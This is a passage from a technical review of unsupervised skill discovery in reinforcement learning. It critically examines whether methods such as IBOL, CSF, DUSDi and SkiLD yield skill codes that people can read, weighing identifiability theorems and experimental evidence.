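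The evidence for a "simpler" mapping is a set of plots. Kim and colleagues trained each method on the ant with a two-dimensional code, then plotted the robot's paths across the floor, giving similar codes similar colours. One row of plots shows six runs for each of eight codes. If paths of the same colour stay together, the code is reliable. Another row shows 2,000 codes drawn from the prior. If the colours change gradually with direction, a person can guess where an untried code will lead.

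"Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning" reports that IBOL's paths looked the least entangled and seemed to cover the most directions in a comparison with DIAYN, VALOR, DADS, SeCTAR and EDL, all using the same linearizer. But the linearizer accounts for part of the improvement. With it, DIAYN, VALOR and DADS learned far more varied paths than without it, and the paths corresponded better to the codes. None of these three methods has a bottleneck, so making the robot easier to steer with the linearizer was enough to make their codes easier to read.

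Judging order by eye works when the differences are large, but it is a weak way to rank several methods that all do fairly well. A simple test would have been to fit a linear rule from the code to the final position on half of the same 2,000 paths and measure its error on the other half. Kim and colleagues did not report such an error or ask people to predict a path from its code.

They tested the effect of β only in a toy world, where a point moves up to 0.1 along each axis per step. Again judging by eye, they found the paths more disentangled and more evenly spread with β = 0.00225 than with 0.225 or 0. Testing the claim requires the comparison with β = 0, which removes only the bottleneck, but they report no such comparison for the ant or any other robot. In the same toy world, removing u and its reward left the paths orderly but slightly noisy, so the resemblance to VALOR doesn't explain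 all of the order.

The maps also show nothing but position, so they can't distinguish running from rolling, although Kim and colleagues present cheetah skills of both kinds.

Each plot also shows paths that fan out from one starting area. METRA's codes were no longer consistent from other starting points, which Park and colleagues attribute to the policy receiving the robot's absolute position as input. IBOL's skill policy also receives this position, although its linearizer does not. Kim and colleagues worried that leaving it out would restrict which skills the policy could learn. The colours may therefore be tidy only for paths that start near the original starting point.

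### What the scores measure

Kim and colleagues compared the methods numerically on the ant, the cheetah, a one-legged hopper and D'Kitty. For each robot, they trained two linearizers and ran every method four times with each linearizer, which gave eight policies per method. All the policies used two-dimensional codes. They drew 2,000 codes per policy and estimated I(Z;S_T), the information the code carries about the robot's final position, along with WSEPIN and SEPIN@1.

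IBOL did better than DIAYN, VALOR and DADS on all three measures for all four robots, and its results generally varied less between runs. The advantage remained with different numbers of bins for estimating mutual information. The evidence is consistent, but none of the three measures depends on how simple the mapping is, and the comparison leaves out factor match.

The estimates may also favour methods whose skills travel far. They use 32 bins for each variable, spanning the range of values from all the runs. If every method shares the same bins, a method whose final positions cover half the range along each axis uses only a quarter of the cells on the map. It can lose up to 2 bits of mutual information as a result, even if its mapping is just as orderly. Changing the number of bins doesn't remove this disadvantage.

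The estimates for the ant also rely on only 2,000 runs per policy, while two code dimensions and two coordinates make about a million combinations of bins. If the estimates are calculated directly from the counts, two unrelated pairs of normally distributed numbers would appear to share 4 to 5 bits of information. This bias makes it harder to distinguish a code that controls the final position from one that doesn't.

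### Turning with a single dial

IBOL's most readable code has only one dimension. Kim and colleagues removed the position coordinates from the input of every network and trained the ant with a single number as its code. The ant learned to turn, and its orientation changed in a regular order as the code z went from −4 to 4. Sweeping the orientation entry of the linearizer's goal from −1 to 1 did not give comparable results, which would make sense if the linearizer responds mainly to a goal's direction and not to its size. The skill policy produced graded turns by using several parts of the goal.

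A person could probably use this code as a dial after seeing a few settings. But a one-dimensional code has nothing to disentangle, so its order must come from another part of the method.

The skill policy can also make up for a poor linearizer. In another test on the ant, Kim and colleagues distorted the goals so that distant points along the map's vertical axis became harder to reach. IBOL still learned skills in many directions, including along that axis, and its paths again looked the most orderly.

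### Using the codes for tasks

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a higher-level controller could use the codes. It learned to choose z, with each component between −2 and 2, for four tasks. The ant had to reach one goal or a series of goals, and the cheetah had to reach a goal or copy a recorded movement along its line. The recordings came from the skills of all four methods, with 1,000 from each policy.

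Over eight runs, the controllers reached goals more successfully with IBOL's skills than with the other methods' skills. They could also use IBOL's skills to copy recordings from the other methods. These results mildly support the claim, because a mapping that changes gradually should help a learning program for much the same reason it helps a person. But the controllers never had to predict what an untried code would do.

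### What later methods kept

Kim, Park and Kim soon moved on to a simpler design. With two colleagues, they listed three drawbacks of IBOL in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*: it can't learn discrete skills, it relies on people to remove the position coordinates from the low-level policy's input, and its two levels bring many settings to tune. Their new method, LSD, has no linearizer and no bottleneck. Its reward is

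(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where s and s′ are consecutive states and φ is a learned map that cannot stretch the distance between states. This is the linearizer's reward with z in place of the goal and φ(s) in place of the raw state. A large reward requires a large movement, so the robot can't satisfy the objective by standing still in different poses.

LSD kept the two-dimensional codes and the coloured maps, but its main comparisons measure how many floor squares the robot visits and how much reward it earns on tasks. LSD beat IBOL on both. *METRA* (2023) builds on this work with a mapping based on temporal distance, the time it takes to get from one state to another.

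Park and colleagues also use a bottleneck, but they apply it to the policy's state input instead of the code. Their policy receives a summary of the state that leaves out what the learned map φ already captures, which includes much of the information about location. On a simulated humanoid, a controller using METRA's skills reached random goals in 52% of trials from the usual starting point and 4% from random ones, compared with 83% and 68% with their method. They also changed skill training in other ways, but when they removed only this summary on a quadruped, the robot did poorly from random starting points, although it still covered a lot of ground. This is a more direct way to make a code mean the same thing everywhere than making its dimensions independent.

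Other researchers kept the word "disentanglement" but changed its meaning or the way to achieve it. Yang and colleagues cite IBOL for the term but score whole skills. Dave and Rueckert credit IBOL with introducing disentanglement to skill discovery. However, they wrongly describe WSEPIN as part of IBOL's training, when Kim and colleagues used it only to score finished policies.

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024) argue in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty like IBOL's cannot achieve disentanglement. They instead assign each component of the code to a prespecified part of the state. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *SUSD*, also give each part of the state its own component, but they add a distance-based reward like LSD's and drop the requirement that the components act independently.

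## Why independent dimensions need not have a meaning

Hu and colleagues' objection to IBOL rests on a theorem from research on images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that if one set of independent variables explains some data, infinitely many other sets explain it equally well, and each variable in those sets mixes all the original ones. Training therefore needs some assumption or information beyond independence to find the variables a person has in mind. In a more recent theorem about skill discovery, the extra information available to the program is which skill produced each movement.

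### Another set of independent variables

The theorem starts with two or more independent variables z, such as the position and size of a shape, and an unknown process that turns them into data x, such as a picture. It states that infinitely many invertible functions f have both of these properties:

- The new variables f(z) have exactly the same distribution as z, so they are independent too.
- Changing any one of the old variables changes all the new ones. (Formally, ∂f_i/∂z_j is non-zero almost everywhere, for every i and j.)

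The proof builds these functions in three steps:

1. Convert each variable to its percentile, then to the value that a standard normal variable has at that percentile.
2. Rotate the resulting point. Independent standard normal variables form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so the rotated variables are independent and standard normal as well. If the rotation matrix has no zero entries, each new variable mixes all the old ones.
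3. Undo the first step, so that each new variable returns to the original scale.

Suppose a robot's speed and body height are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one run, the speed is 0.9 and the height is 0.5. The matching standard normal values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.82. If the speed drops to 0.5 and the height stays the same, both new variables drop to 0.5. Over many runs, the new variables are still independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but neither is speed or height.

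A method that uses only the data can't determine whether the true variables are z or f(z). Any process that produces x from z can also produce it from f(z) by first undoing f, and every x remains equally likely under both. Suppose training finds speed and height perfectly. If the true variables had been the two mixtures instead, the data would have looked the same and training would still have returned speed and height, which would be completely entangled with respect to the mixtures.

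### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs assumptions about the model to single out some of the possible solutions, and assumptions about the data to make those solutions match reality. They add that real data may have structure that such assumptions can exploit, so the theorem does not rule out success in a particular case.

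It also doesn't apply to a code with one dimension, because a continuous and invertible function that preserves the distribution can then only leave every value as it is or reverse their order. IBOL turned the ant with a one-dimensional code, so this kind of mixing can't affect that code.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover independent variables, up to their order and scale, by assuming that they are not normally distributed and that the data are a linear mixture of them. In the example above, speed and height fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose two coordinates are not independent, because at the far right corner the vertical coordinate can take only one value. The function f keeps its outputs independent only by bending the space, which a linear mixture cannot do. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*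 (Nelson et al., 2026) reports that applying ICA to the latents of an ordinary autoencoder after training achieved state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks. With a large model of cell microscopy images, the same approach separated biological variation from technical differences between batches.

ICA has to exclude normal distributions because rotating them produces no detectable change. Kim and colleagues used a standard normal prior for the codes of every method they compared. METRA and related methods draw codes uniformly from a sphere, which also looks the same after any rotation. Neither prior leads training to favor one set of axes over another.

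In an earlier version of the experiments in *A Sober Look*, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each, on seven image datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. Some runs scored well, but no quantity computable without labels, such as reconstruction error or total correlation, reliably identified them.

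Independence was also hard to achieve. Stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the encoder's noisy samples less correlated. But researchers normally use the average of those samples as the latent, and for most methods the dimensions of that average became more correlated as the penalty increased.

### Skills spread over a disc

In skill discovery, the program draws the code itself, so the code isn't hidden, but its meaning is still ambiguous. A trained policy π(a|s,z) can be turned into a second one, π(a|s,f(z)), where f transforms the code without changing its distribution. The robot then follows the same paths equally often under both policies. The mutual information between code and states is also the same, and a discriminator that accounts for f gives the same reward. If f is a rotation, the second policy doesn't need a more complicated network, because the weights that first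 process the code can absorb the rotation.

The evenly filled disc that Kim and colleagues mention has this ambiguity. A disc looks the same after every rotation, so east and north describe it no better than any other pair of perpendicular axes, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help to choose between them.

The example is about symmetry, not independence. A robot at the eastern edge of the disc can't also be far to the north, so its two coordinates are dependent. Its distance from the centre and its direction are independent, and many people would find "eight metres, north-east" at least as natural as a pair of coordinates. But the theorem applies to that pair too, so infinitely many independent pairs mix distance with direction.

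A rotated code is still fairly easy to read, as the position example in the section on scores showed, but other functions make a code harder to read. Suppose the direction of a two-dimensional code sets the robot's heading, and the code's distance from the origin sets how far the robot goes. Suppose the heading then turns by an extra 90 degrees for every unit of that distance. Codes at distance 1 now send the robot 90 degrees off its old heading, and codes at distance 2 send it the opposite way. The two dimensions are still independent standard normal variables, and the robot still covers the same disc, but raising one dimension from zero makes the destination curl around the centre.

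Independence permits this swirl and much tighter ones, although in IBOL the noise in the encoder's output discourages the tighter ones.

### How far the objection to IBOL reaches

Hu and colleagues object that IBOL encourages disentanglement with a penalty like the β-VAE's, and that Locatello and colleagues showed such a penalty can't achieve it. This overstates the theorem, which shows that the penalty doesn't guarantee disentanglement, though a particular run may still achieve it. They also don't compare their own method with IBOL, so they offer no experimental evidence on this point.

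Nothing in IBOL's objective refers to east, north or any other named factor. If a dimension of the code lines up with one of them, something other than independence must be responsible. One possible cause is the form of the encoder. Variational autoencoders usually add a separate amount of noise to each dimension. If a robot travels much farther east and west than north and south, the encoder may do better with different amounts of noise for those two directions, which is only possible if each has its own dimension. If the robot's positions fill a disc evenly, this reason for separating the two directions no longer applies.

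The objection mainly weakens Kim and colleagues' explanation that IBOL's skills are easier to interpret because the dimensions are disentangled, since independent dimensions could just as well have produced the swirl. It has little bearing on their scores, because they cite the same theorem to explain why they leave out factor match, and a mixed code can do well on the scores they do use. It also has little bearing on their plots, since a rotated code would produce colours that change just as gradually.

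Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by supplying the factors by hand, which is the kind of additional information that the theorem calls for.

### Recovering variables up to a stated transformation

A result that overcomes the theorem is called an identifiability guarantee. It has to state which variables training recovers and what remains unknown about them. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, a process g turns the true variables into observations, an encoder turns these into features, and the two together must equal some function h from an agreed class. Here are three common classes, for a robot whose true variables are its positions east and north:

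| What may remain unknown | Features that satisfy the guarantee |
|---|---|
| Order and scale | −3 × north, 2 × east |
| Order, scale and a smooth bend in each variable | north + north³, 2 × east |
| Any invertible linear map, possibly with a shift | east + north, 2 × east − north |

Only the guarantees in the first two rows give each feature its own meaning. Under the guarantee in the last row, the features contain all the information, but a reader may have to combine them to recover it.

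In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee of that last kind, which they describe as the first for representation learning in reinforcement learning. The extra information comes from the codes. An image method has only pictures to learn from, but a skill discovery method also has the code that was active at every step.

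### Contrastive successor features

Their theorem concerns contrastive successor features (CSF), a simplified relative of METRA that Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, developed. The code z is a random vector of length 1. An encoder φ turns each observation o into a list of features with as many entries as the code. The observation can be the state itself or a camera image. A critic, which plays the part of DIAYN's discriminator, then estimates the code from two consecutive observations o and o′:

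q(z|φ(o),φ(o′)) = p(z) exp[(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z] / average over all codes z̃ of exp[(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z̃]

The dot is the inner product, as in the linearizer's reward. Suppose there are four equally likely codes, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a step changes the features by (2, 0). The inner products are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the critic's probabilities for the codes are 77.6%, 10.5%, 1.4% and 10.5%.

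Training adjusts the encoder to raise the probability of the code that was really active. The policy receives a reward of the same form as LSD's,

(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z

which is 2 for this step if the code was (1, 0), and −2 if it was (−1, 0). The "successor features" are predictions of how much each feature will change in the future, and training uses them to work out which actions will earn the most reward.

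Rewarding changes in state has an advantage over rewarding the features of a single state. An ant heading east and an ant heading north may pass through the same spot, where a method that uses only their current position can't tell them apart, but one that uses their change in position can.

CSF performed about as well as METRA on most tasks, but its performance depended heavily on the form of the critic. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the difference φ(o′) − φ(o) with a single network that took both states, or replaced the inner product with a distance measure, the ant covered far less of the floor.

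### When skills count as diverse

The theorem requires diverse skills. Reizinger and colleagues call a policy diverse if an ideal discriminator can uniquely infer the code from two consecutive states. Alternatively, they require any two codes to produce different distributions of next states.

Two codes can produce different distributions of actions and still be hard to tell apart. Suppose code A moves a robot east on 60% of steps and west on the rest, and code B does the reverse. An observer who sees a single step can identify the code with only 60% accuracy.

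A policy that chooses its actions completely at random, and so has the highest possible entropy, fails both versions. Its actions don't depend on the code, so the average change in the features is the same for every z. Codes are spread evenly over the sphere, so their average is zero. The average reward is the product of these two averages, so it is also zero. A policy that always moved the features two units in the direction of z would receive a reward of 2 per step.

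Reizinger and colleagues use this result to explain the drawbacks of rewarding random actions. But their proof covers only a completely random policy. A policy trained with a small entropy bonus, like DIAYN's, can still depend strongly on its code, and the proof doesn't show that the bonus does harm in that case.

### The assumptions

Besides diversity, the theorem needs several conditions, and some are much more plausible than others.

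- **Enough skills.** Every point in the feature space must be a weighted sum of the codes, with weights that add up to 1 (negative weights are allowed). In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are not enough, because such sums never leave the line through them. A third code off that line is sufficient. In d dimensions, this takes at least d + 1 codes. CSF keeps drawing new ones, so it meets the condition easily.
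- **A direction for each skill.** Every step must change the state by the same total amount, in a direction that clusters around z. The probability of a change is proportional to exp[κ z·(s′ − s)], where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. This is hard to believe of a whole robot. When an ant walks, its legs swing back and forth, so the changes in its joint angles keep reversing while z stays fixed.
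- **No favoured direction overall.** Across all skills, the state must change equally often in every direction. A finite set of skills can achieve this only approximately, and a robot's height normally varies far less than its position.
- **A recognisable skill at every step.** This is the strict version of diversity, and it conflicts with the clustering just described, in which every skill has some chance of producing every direction. With the four codes above and κ = 2, even a perfect discriminator could be only 77.6% sure of the code after a step exactly along (1, 0). The looser version of diversity avoids the conflict.
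- **A perfectly trained critic.** CSF has the required inner product by design, but nobody can check that training has found the best possible solution. Zheng and colleagues also multiply one term of the objective by 5 because it works better, so the method in use differs slightly from the one in the theorem.
- **Observations that reveal the state.** No two states may produce the same observation. This is trivial when the encoder receives the state itself. A single camera image can hide a leg, and it doesn't show how fast the joints are moving.

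Reizinger and colleagues cite histograms by Zheng and colleagues as evidence that CSF meets the two conditions on directions. However, the histograms show METRA's features for an ant, with only two dimensions. They have the expected shape, with changes in the features clustering around z and, across all codes, pointing equally often in every direction. But these are changes in learned features, whereas the theorem makes assumptions about the true states. The changes also varied in length from step to step, although their average squared length was very close to 1.

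The reward also doesn't guarantee diverse skills. Reizinger and colleagues argue that a policy can always improve by making its movements depend more on the code, but Yang and colleagues showed that maximising mutual information doesn't necessarily produce well-separated skills.

### From codes to state features

If the assumptions hold, the features are a linear function of the true state:

φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s)

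where A is an unknown matrix. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that φ(o) = As, although a constant added to every φ(o) would cancel out in the difference, so the features could also be shifted.

The inner product does most of the work, as a short version of the argument shows for equally likely codes:

1. By assumption, the logarithm of the probability that code z_i produced a given change of state is κ z_i·(s′ − s), plus a term that is the same for all codes.
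2. The critic's logarithm for the same code is z_i·(φ(o′) − φ(o)), again plus a common term.
3. A perfect critic gives the true probabilities. Subtracting the expressions for two codes removes the common terms and leaves (z_i − z_j)·(φ(o′) − φ(o)) = κ(z_i − z_j)·(s′ − s).
4. With enough skills, the differences z_i − z_j cover every direction, so the equation can hold for all pairs only if φ(o′) − φ(o) = κ(s′ − s).

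The features are now a scaled copy of the state, and each dimension of the code matches one state variable, which is more than the theorem guarantees. The match follows from the assumption that code z changes the state in the direction z, measured along the state's own axes. Nothing in CSF's training enforces this. If code z instead moves the state in directions around Mz, where M is a rotation, the same steps give φ(o′) − φ(o) = κMᵀ(s′ − s), where Mᵀ is the reverse rotation. The critic is just as accurate and the reward just as high. The unknown matrix A accounts for this ambiguity.

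### Measuring the linear relationship

Reizinger and colleagues trained CSF on a simulated cheetah, ant and quadruped that observed their own states, and on a quadruped that observed only camera images. They gave the encoder as many features as there were true state variables (29 for the ant). They then fitted a linear map from the features to the state and measured its R².

When the encoder received states, the fit was strong for both the features and their changes, with R² in the plots roughly between 0.9 and 1 for the cheetah and the ant, and somewhat lower for the quadruped. With camera images, the features still predicted the state well, but changes in the features had only a moderate linear relationship to changes in the state. This is a partial failure because the theorem directly describes the changes. Small changes between consecutive images are also harder to measure, since errors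 in both images affect the result.

The camera experiment is more informative, because an encoder that receives the state can score perfectly by copying its input. Reizinger and colleagues point this out but note that training could have discarded some of the information. They also added skip-connections to the encoder, which pass the input around some of its layers, to help identifiability. Such a network may be nearly linear before any training, so a high R² is weaker evidence about CSF than it seems.

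A further experiment trained the ant with a fixed set of 3, 5, 10, 29, 100 or 500 skill codes instead of constantly drawing new ones. Small sets led to a lower R² and less coverage of the floor, as the theorem would suggest, while larger sets could give a high R². (With 29 features, the formal condition requires at least 30 codes.) But an ant with only a few skills also sees less of its surroundings, so the lower R² may come from less varied data rather than from failing to meet the formal condition.

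Reizinger and colleagues also varied the number of features on the ant, trying 2, 5, 15, 29 and 40. With few features, a linear map could not recover the whole state, yet the best skills did well on tasks. A robot can therefore have useful skills without recoverable state features. CSF was designed for a small number of features, and its performance was sensitive to increasing that number.

For a robot with 29 state variables, the theorem doesn't cover a two-dimensional code, which a person could easily explore by hand. A 29-dimensional code can meet the theorem's condition, but few people could keep track of that many dimensions.

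### What a reader can do with the map

The theorem describes what the encoder's features contain. It doesn't give a meaning to any dimension of z. Still, combining it with the reward produces something useful to a reader:

(φ(o′) − φ(o))·z = A(s′ − s)·z = (s′ − s)·(Aᵀz)

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. For each state variable, Aᵀz lists the reward the policy got for raising that variable by one unit. Someone who has the true states, for example from a simulator, can fit A and translate any code into these rewards.

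Suppose the first feature rises by 2 for each metre east and by 1 for each metre north, while the second rises by 1 for each metre north and does not change with movement east. The code (1, 0) then rewards two parts east to one part north, and (0, 1) rewards only movement north. To reward movement due east, a person has to combine the dimensions and choose (0.71, −0.71). The second dimension matches north only by chance. Another random seed could produce a different matrix, and the reader would then need to fit the map again.

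The translation has limits even when the fit is perfect. It gives the direction in which the policy was rewarded for changing the state, but the robot may be unable to move that way or may have learned to do so badly. Ignoring the usual discount on later rewards, the rewards over an episode add up to the total change in the features multiplied by z, so they depend on where the robot starts and finishes, not on its route or gait. With 29 state variables, the translated code is also hard to picture because it is a weighted sum of all 29, many of them joint angles and speeds.

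Reizinger and colleagues measured how well the features predict the state. To test whether the map helps someone read a code, a researcher would have to translate codes the robot has not yet run, predict the resulting changes, and compare the predictions with what the robot does.

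## One latent component for each part of the state

With contrastive successor features, a person has to work out what a code means after training, and again for every new network. Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery (DUSDi), by Hu and colleagues, fixes part of the meaning before training. A person divides the state into named factors, and each factor gets its own component of the latent code.

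The DUSDi paper gives the example of an agent that learns to drive by controlling a car's speed, steering and headlights. If every change of code affects all three, the agent can only switch on the headlights by finding another code that also keeps the car at the same speed and on the same course. A DUSDi code has a separate component for each factor, and the agent can set all three at once.

Researchers call a state that comes divided in this way a factored state. Many simulators provide one, because they already store each object separately.

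### Rewarding one link and penalising the others

With N factors, the code is a list (z¹, …, z^N). Each component is a whole number from 1 to k, and the program draws the components independently. Training aims to maximise

Σ_i [ I(S^i;Z^i) − λ I(S^¬i;Z^i) ]

where S^i is factor number i and S^¬i is all the other factors together. The first term rewards a component for controlling its own factor, and the second penalises it for leaving traces in the rest of the state.

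Suppose the car's speed component has four settings, each with its own speed. The speed then gives 2 bits of information about the setting. If the headlights also come on for two of the four settings, they give 1 bit about the setting, and the component's contribution falls from 2 to 2 − λ.

Headlights that are either on or off can carry at most 1 bit of information. If they follow the speed component, they can't also follow their own, and the first term for their own component drops from 1 bit to 0. With λ at 0.1, this loss is ten times the penalty. For factors with few possible values, this limit may therefore account for most of the separation between components. The penalty matters more for a position, which can carry information about several components at once. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in all their experiments, so they did not test what happens without the penalty.

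λ is kept below 1 because a robot can't always change one factor alone. Suppose a robot can move a ball only by pushing it with a stick. If a component places the ball in one of four spots, the ball's position gives 2 bits of information about the component, but so does the stick's. The component then contributes 2 − 2λ, which is 1.8 when λ is 0.1. If λ is 1, the contribution is 0 and the robot gains nothing by moving the ball. If λ is above 1, the robot does better by leaving the ball alone.

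As in DIAYN, discriminators stand in for the true probabilities. Each component has two. One guesses the component from its own factor, and the other guesses it from all the remaining factors. The reward at each step is

Σ_i [ log q(z^i|s^i) − λ log q(z^i|s^¬i) ]

The second discriminator creates a problem that DIAYN does not have. A discriminator gives a lower bound on mutual information, which is safe when training should raise that quantity, but a penalty needs an upper bound. With a penalty weight of 0.1, if the true leak is 1 bit and the discriminator detects only 0.3, the penalty is 0.03 instead of 0.1. The policy also gets more reward when this discriminator fails, so it may learn to make a leak harder to detect instead of removing it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in a footnote and keep the lower bound because upper bounds are complicated to compute.

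DUSDi also splits the value function, the network that estimates how much reward the policy will collect, by training one for each component and adding up the results. It does this because ten components give the reward twenty terms, and their sum doesn't show which component an action helped. Splitting the value function helped the discriminators guess each component from its own factor much more accurately in two complex environments, but made little difference in the simplest one.

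### Near-zero disentanglement in a predictable code

Hu and colleagues used the DCI scores to check the result in three simulated environments. In 2D Gunner, a point moves around a 2D plane, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. In Multi-Particle, one controller runs ten agents, each of which can use only its own station. In iGibson, a wheeled robot with an arm moves around a room and switches appliances on and off by remote control.

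The baseline, multi-channel DIAYN, has the same latent components but maximises the mutual information I(S;Z) between the whole state and the whole code. For each method, the researchers trained policies with three random seeds and ran them for 100,000 steps, changing the code every 50 steps. They used the state factors as the true factors when computing the scores.

| Environment and method | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
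|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Gunner, DUSDi | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| 2D Gunner, multi-channel DIAYN | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle, DUSDi | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.849 |
| Multi-Particle, multi-channel DIAYN | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.791 |
| iGibson, DUSDi | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| iGibson, multi-channel DIAYN | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.752 |

The baseline's informativeness is only a little lower than DUSDi's, so a code can be informative and still almost completely entangled. Some of that accuracy may come from factors that rarely change, which can't be ruled out because the comparison includes no score for a random code. The near-zero disentanglement is unsurprising because the baseline's objective doesn't depend on which behaviour is assigned to which code. In 2D Gunner the code has three components with five settings each, and the objective stays the same however the behaviours are rearranged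 among the 125 combinations.

DUSDi's advantage is large and appears in all three environments, but the test uses the same factors as training. High scores therefore show that training achieved what its objective rewards, but not that a person would pick these factors. Multi-channel DIAYN never received the division into factors, so its components could match them only by luck. The comparison is good evidence that supplying the factors works, but weak evidence about whether DUSDi uses them better than another method would.

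Hu and colleagues point out that if the components act independently, someone can set them all to 1, then all to 2, and so on, and watch every factor at once. Five trials are then enough to see every setting of every component. Learning an entangled code of the same size could take 125 trials in 2D Gunner and 9,765,625 in Multi-Particle.

They make this argument about a program that chooses codes, and their task results fit it. After the skills had been trained for four million steps without a task reward, a higher-level controller learned to pick a new code every 50 steps. On the tasks in the three environments above, the controller learned faster and scored higher with DUSDi's skills than with DIAYN's. DUSDi also beat METRA on most tasks. The controller learned even faster when the researchers used their knowledge of which component affects which reward to update only the relevant part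 of it.

There was no clear gain on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Hu and colleagues had expected this because Walker's tasks only involve moving the body from place to place. Two of its factors are the body's position and velocity, and a robot can't change its position without velocity.

### Which factor, but not how

A reader of a DUSDi code knows from the start which component concerns the speed, but not what setting 3 of that component does to it. As with the shuffled headings earlier, the objective doesn't favour any order of the settings, so someone who has tried settings 1 and 2 still can't predict setting 3.

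The factors can also be too broad to be informative. In iGibson, the state has 42 numbers, divided into the robot's location, the appliances, the objects in view and the robot's joints. A reader can learn from a component labelled "appliances" that some appliance will change, but not which one or how. No component covers the joints because Hu and colleagues, to encourage more meaningful exploration, left them out of the objective for every skill-discovery method. Two skills whose codes look identical to the reader could therefore be carried out in different postures.

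With continuous codes, the ambiguity from the previous section remains within each factor. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah give each factor a code of two numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. In their simulated kitchen, 33 state variables describe the robot's arm, and the arm's two code numbers could be rotated into each other without changing the reward. Supplying the factors prevents one code from mixing the arm with the butter, but it doesn't determine which aspect of the arm's state each number represents.

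A person can supply more information to fix this. Hu and colleagues restricted the values that a factor takes by setting a discriminator's output by hand. This kept the iGibson robot near a whiteboard, where it learned various ways of wiping the board. In the extreme case, a person specifies which value of the factor belongs to each setting of the latent component. The component then has a known meaning, provided that the policy learns to produce those values, but there is less left to discover because a person has chosen the robot's goals.

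### Factors that change together

The five-trial shortcut fails when factors depend on each other. If a component's effect depends on one other factor, a reader has to try all 25 pairs of settings. If it depends on two, the reader has to try 125 combinations, which is every possible code when there are three components. Hu and colleagues expect most factors to depend on only a few others. That seems reasonable for separate objects in a room, but less so for the height, tilt and speed of one robot's body.

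The penalty also misses side effects that are the same for every setting of a component. As Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) point out in *Focused Skill Discovery*, it only discourages the settings from affecting other factors differently. If a robot arm knocks over a cup of coffee whichever setting its gripper component has, the setting can't be inferred from the cup, so the penalty is zero.

They tested this in small grid worlds. In one, MudWorld, an agent must get muddy to reach a piece of treasure, and it then leaves mud on the floor until it washes in a puddle. Suppose a component has two equally likely settings, one for fetching the treasure and one for leaving it. Mud on the agent reveals the setting, a leak of 1 bit. The policy can remove the leak and satisfy the penalty by getting muddy in both cases, but this makes the floor dirtier.

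Colaço Carr and colleagues replace the penalty with one that grows with the change in every factor the skill isn't supposed to affect. Unlike the DUSDi versions, their treasure skills wash off the mud. A higher-level controller then had to fetch the treasure and reach a corner while leaving fewer than five muddy cells. Across 50 training runs per method, only controllers using the new skills succeeded, but not when the penalty was removed. The new skills also kept the floor cleaner when the task reward didn't depend on the mud.

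An effect that always happens is easy to predict once a reader knows about it, but the component's label doesn't mention it. Someone who believes that the gripper component affects only the gripper won't expect what happens to the coffee. The alternative penalty makes such labels more trustworthy, but in these experiments it compared only the first and last states, so a skill could change anything along the way if it restored everything by the end. The worlds tested were also simple enough for the policy to be a lookup table.

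Neither penalty can separate factors that physics ties together: the treasure skill still has to pass through the mud.

### Codes for interactions

Many useful tasks require one object to affect another, and a separate component for each object doesn't describe that effect. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the interaction itself in the code. One part of the code is a table of yes-or-no entries that specifies which factors should influence which. The other is an arbitrary number, as in DIAYN, that selects among different ways of producing the same interaction.

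The method has to detect interactions in order to reward them. It trains a model to predict each factor's next value, then compares the predictions with and without knowledge of another factor:

log [ p(next value | all factors) / p(next value | all factors except one) ]

Suppose a rag becomes wet, and the model gave this a probability of 0.9 with the sink's state as input and 0.1 without it. The ratio is 9, or 3.2 bits, so the sink evidently influenced the rag. The method records an interaction if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The policy receives a reward only when the whole recorded table matches the table in the code, with a bonus if a discriminator can also identify the arbitrary number.

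Most tables are impossible to achieve. The six factors in Cleaning Car, one of the test environments, are an agent, a sink, a rag, a car, some soap and a bucket. Each table has 42 entries, which record whether each factor and the agent's action influence each factor, so there are about 4.4 trillion different tables. SkiLD therefore chooses targets only from interactions that have already occurred, often by accident, and favours the rare ones. Once the agent learns to pick up the rag, the rag is more likely to end up in the sink, which adds a new target.

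Wang and colleagues ran the trained skills for 500 episodes with random codes. With SkiLD's skills, the agent picked up the rag in 92.5% of episodes, soaked it in the sink in 25.5%, and used it to clean the car in 19.0%. With DIAYN's skills, it picked up the rag in 9.0% and never soaked it or cleaned the car with it. SkiLD did best on nine of ten tasks across four environments. It was the only method with any success at cleaning the rag with soap or cutting a peach with a knife, though it usually failed at both.

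Half of a SkiLD code has a meaning before training begins. Anyone who knows the factors can translate a table into "the rag changes the car". But the counts from random codes only measure which interactions the repertoire contains, and a reader would need to know how often the robot carries out the interaction in its code.

### Commanding a real robot

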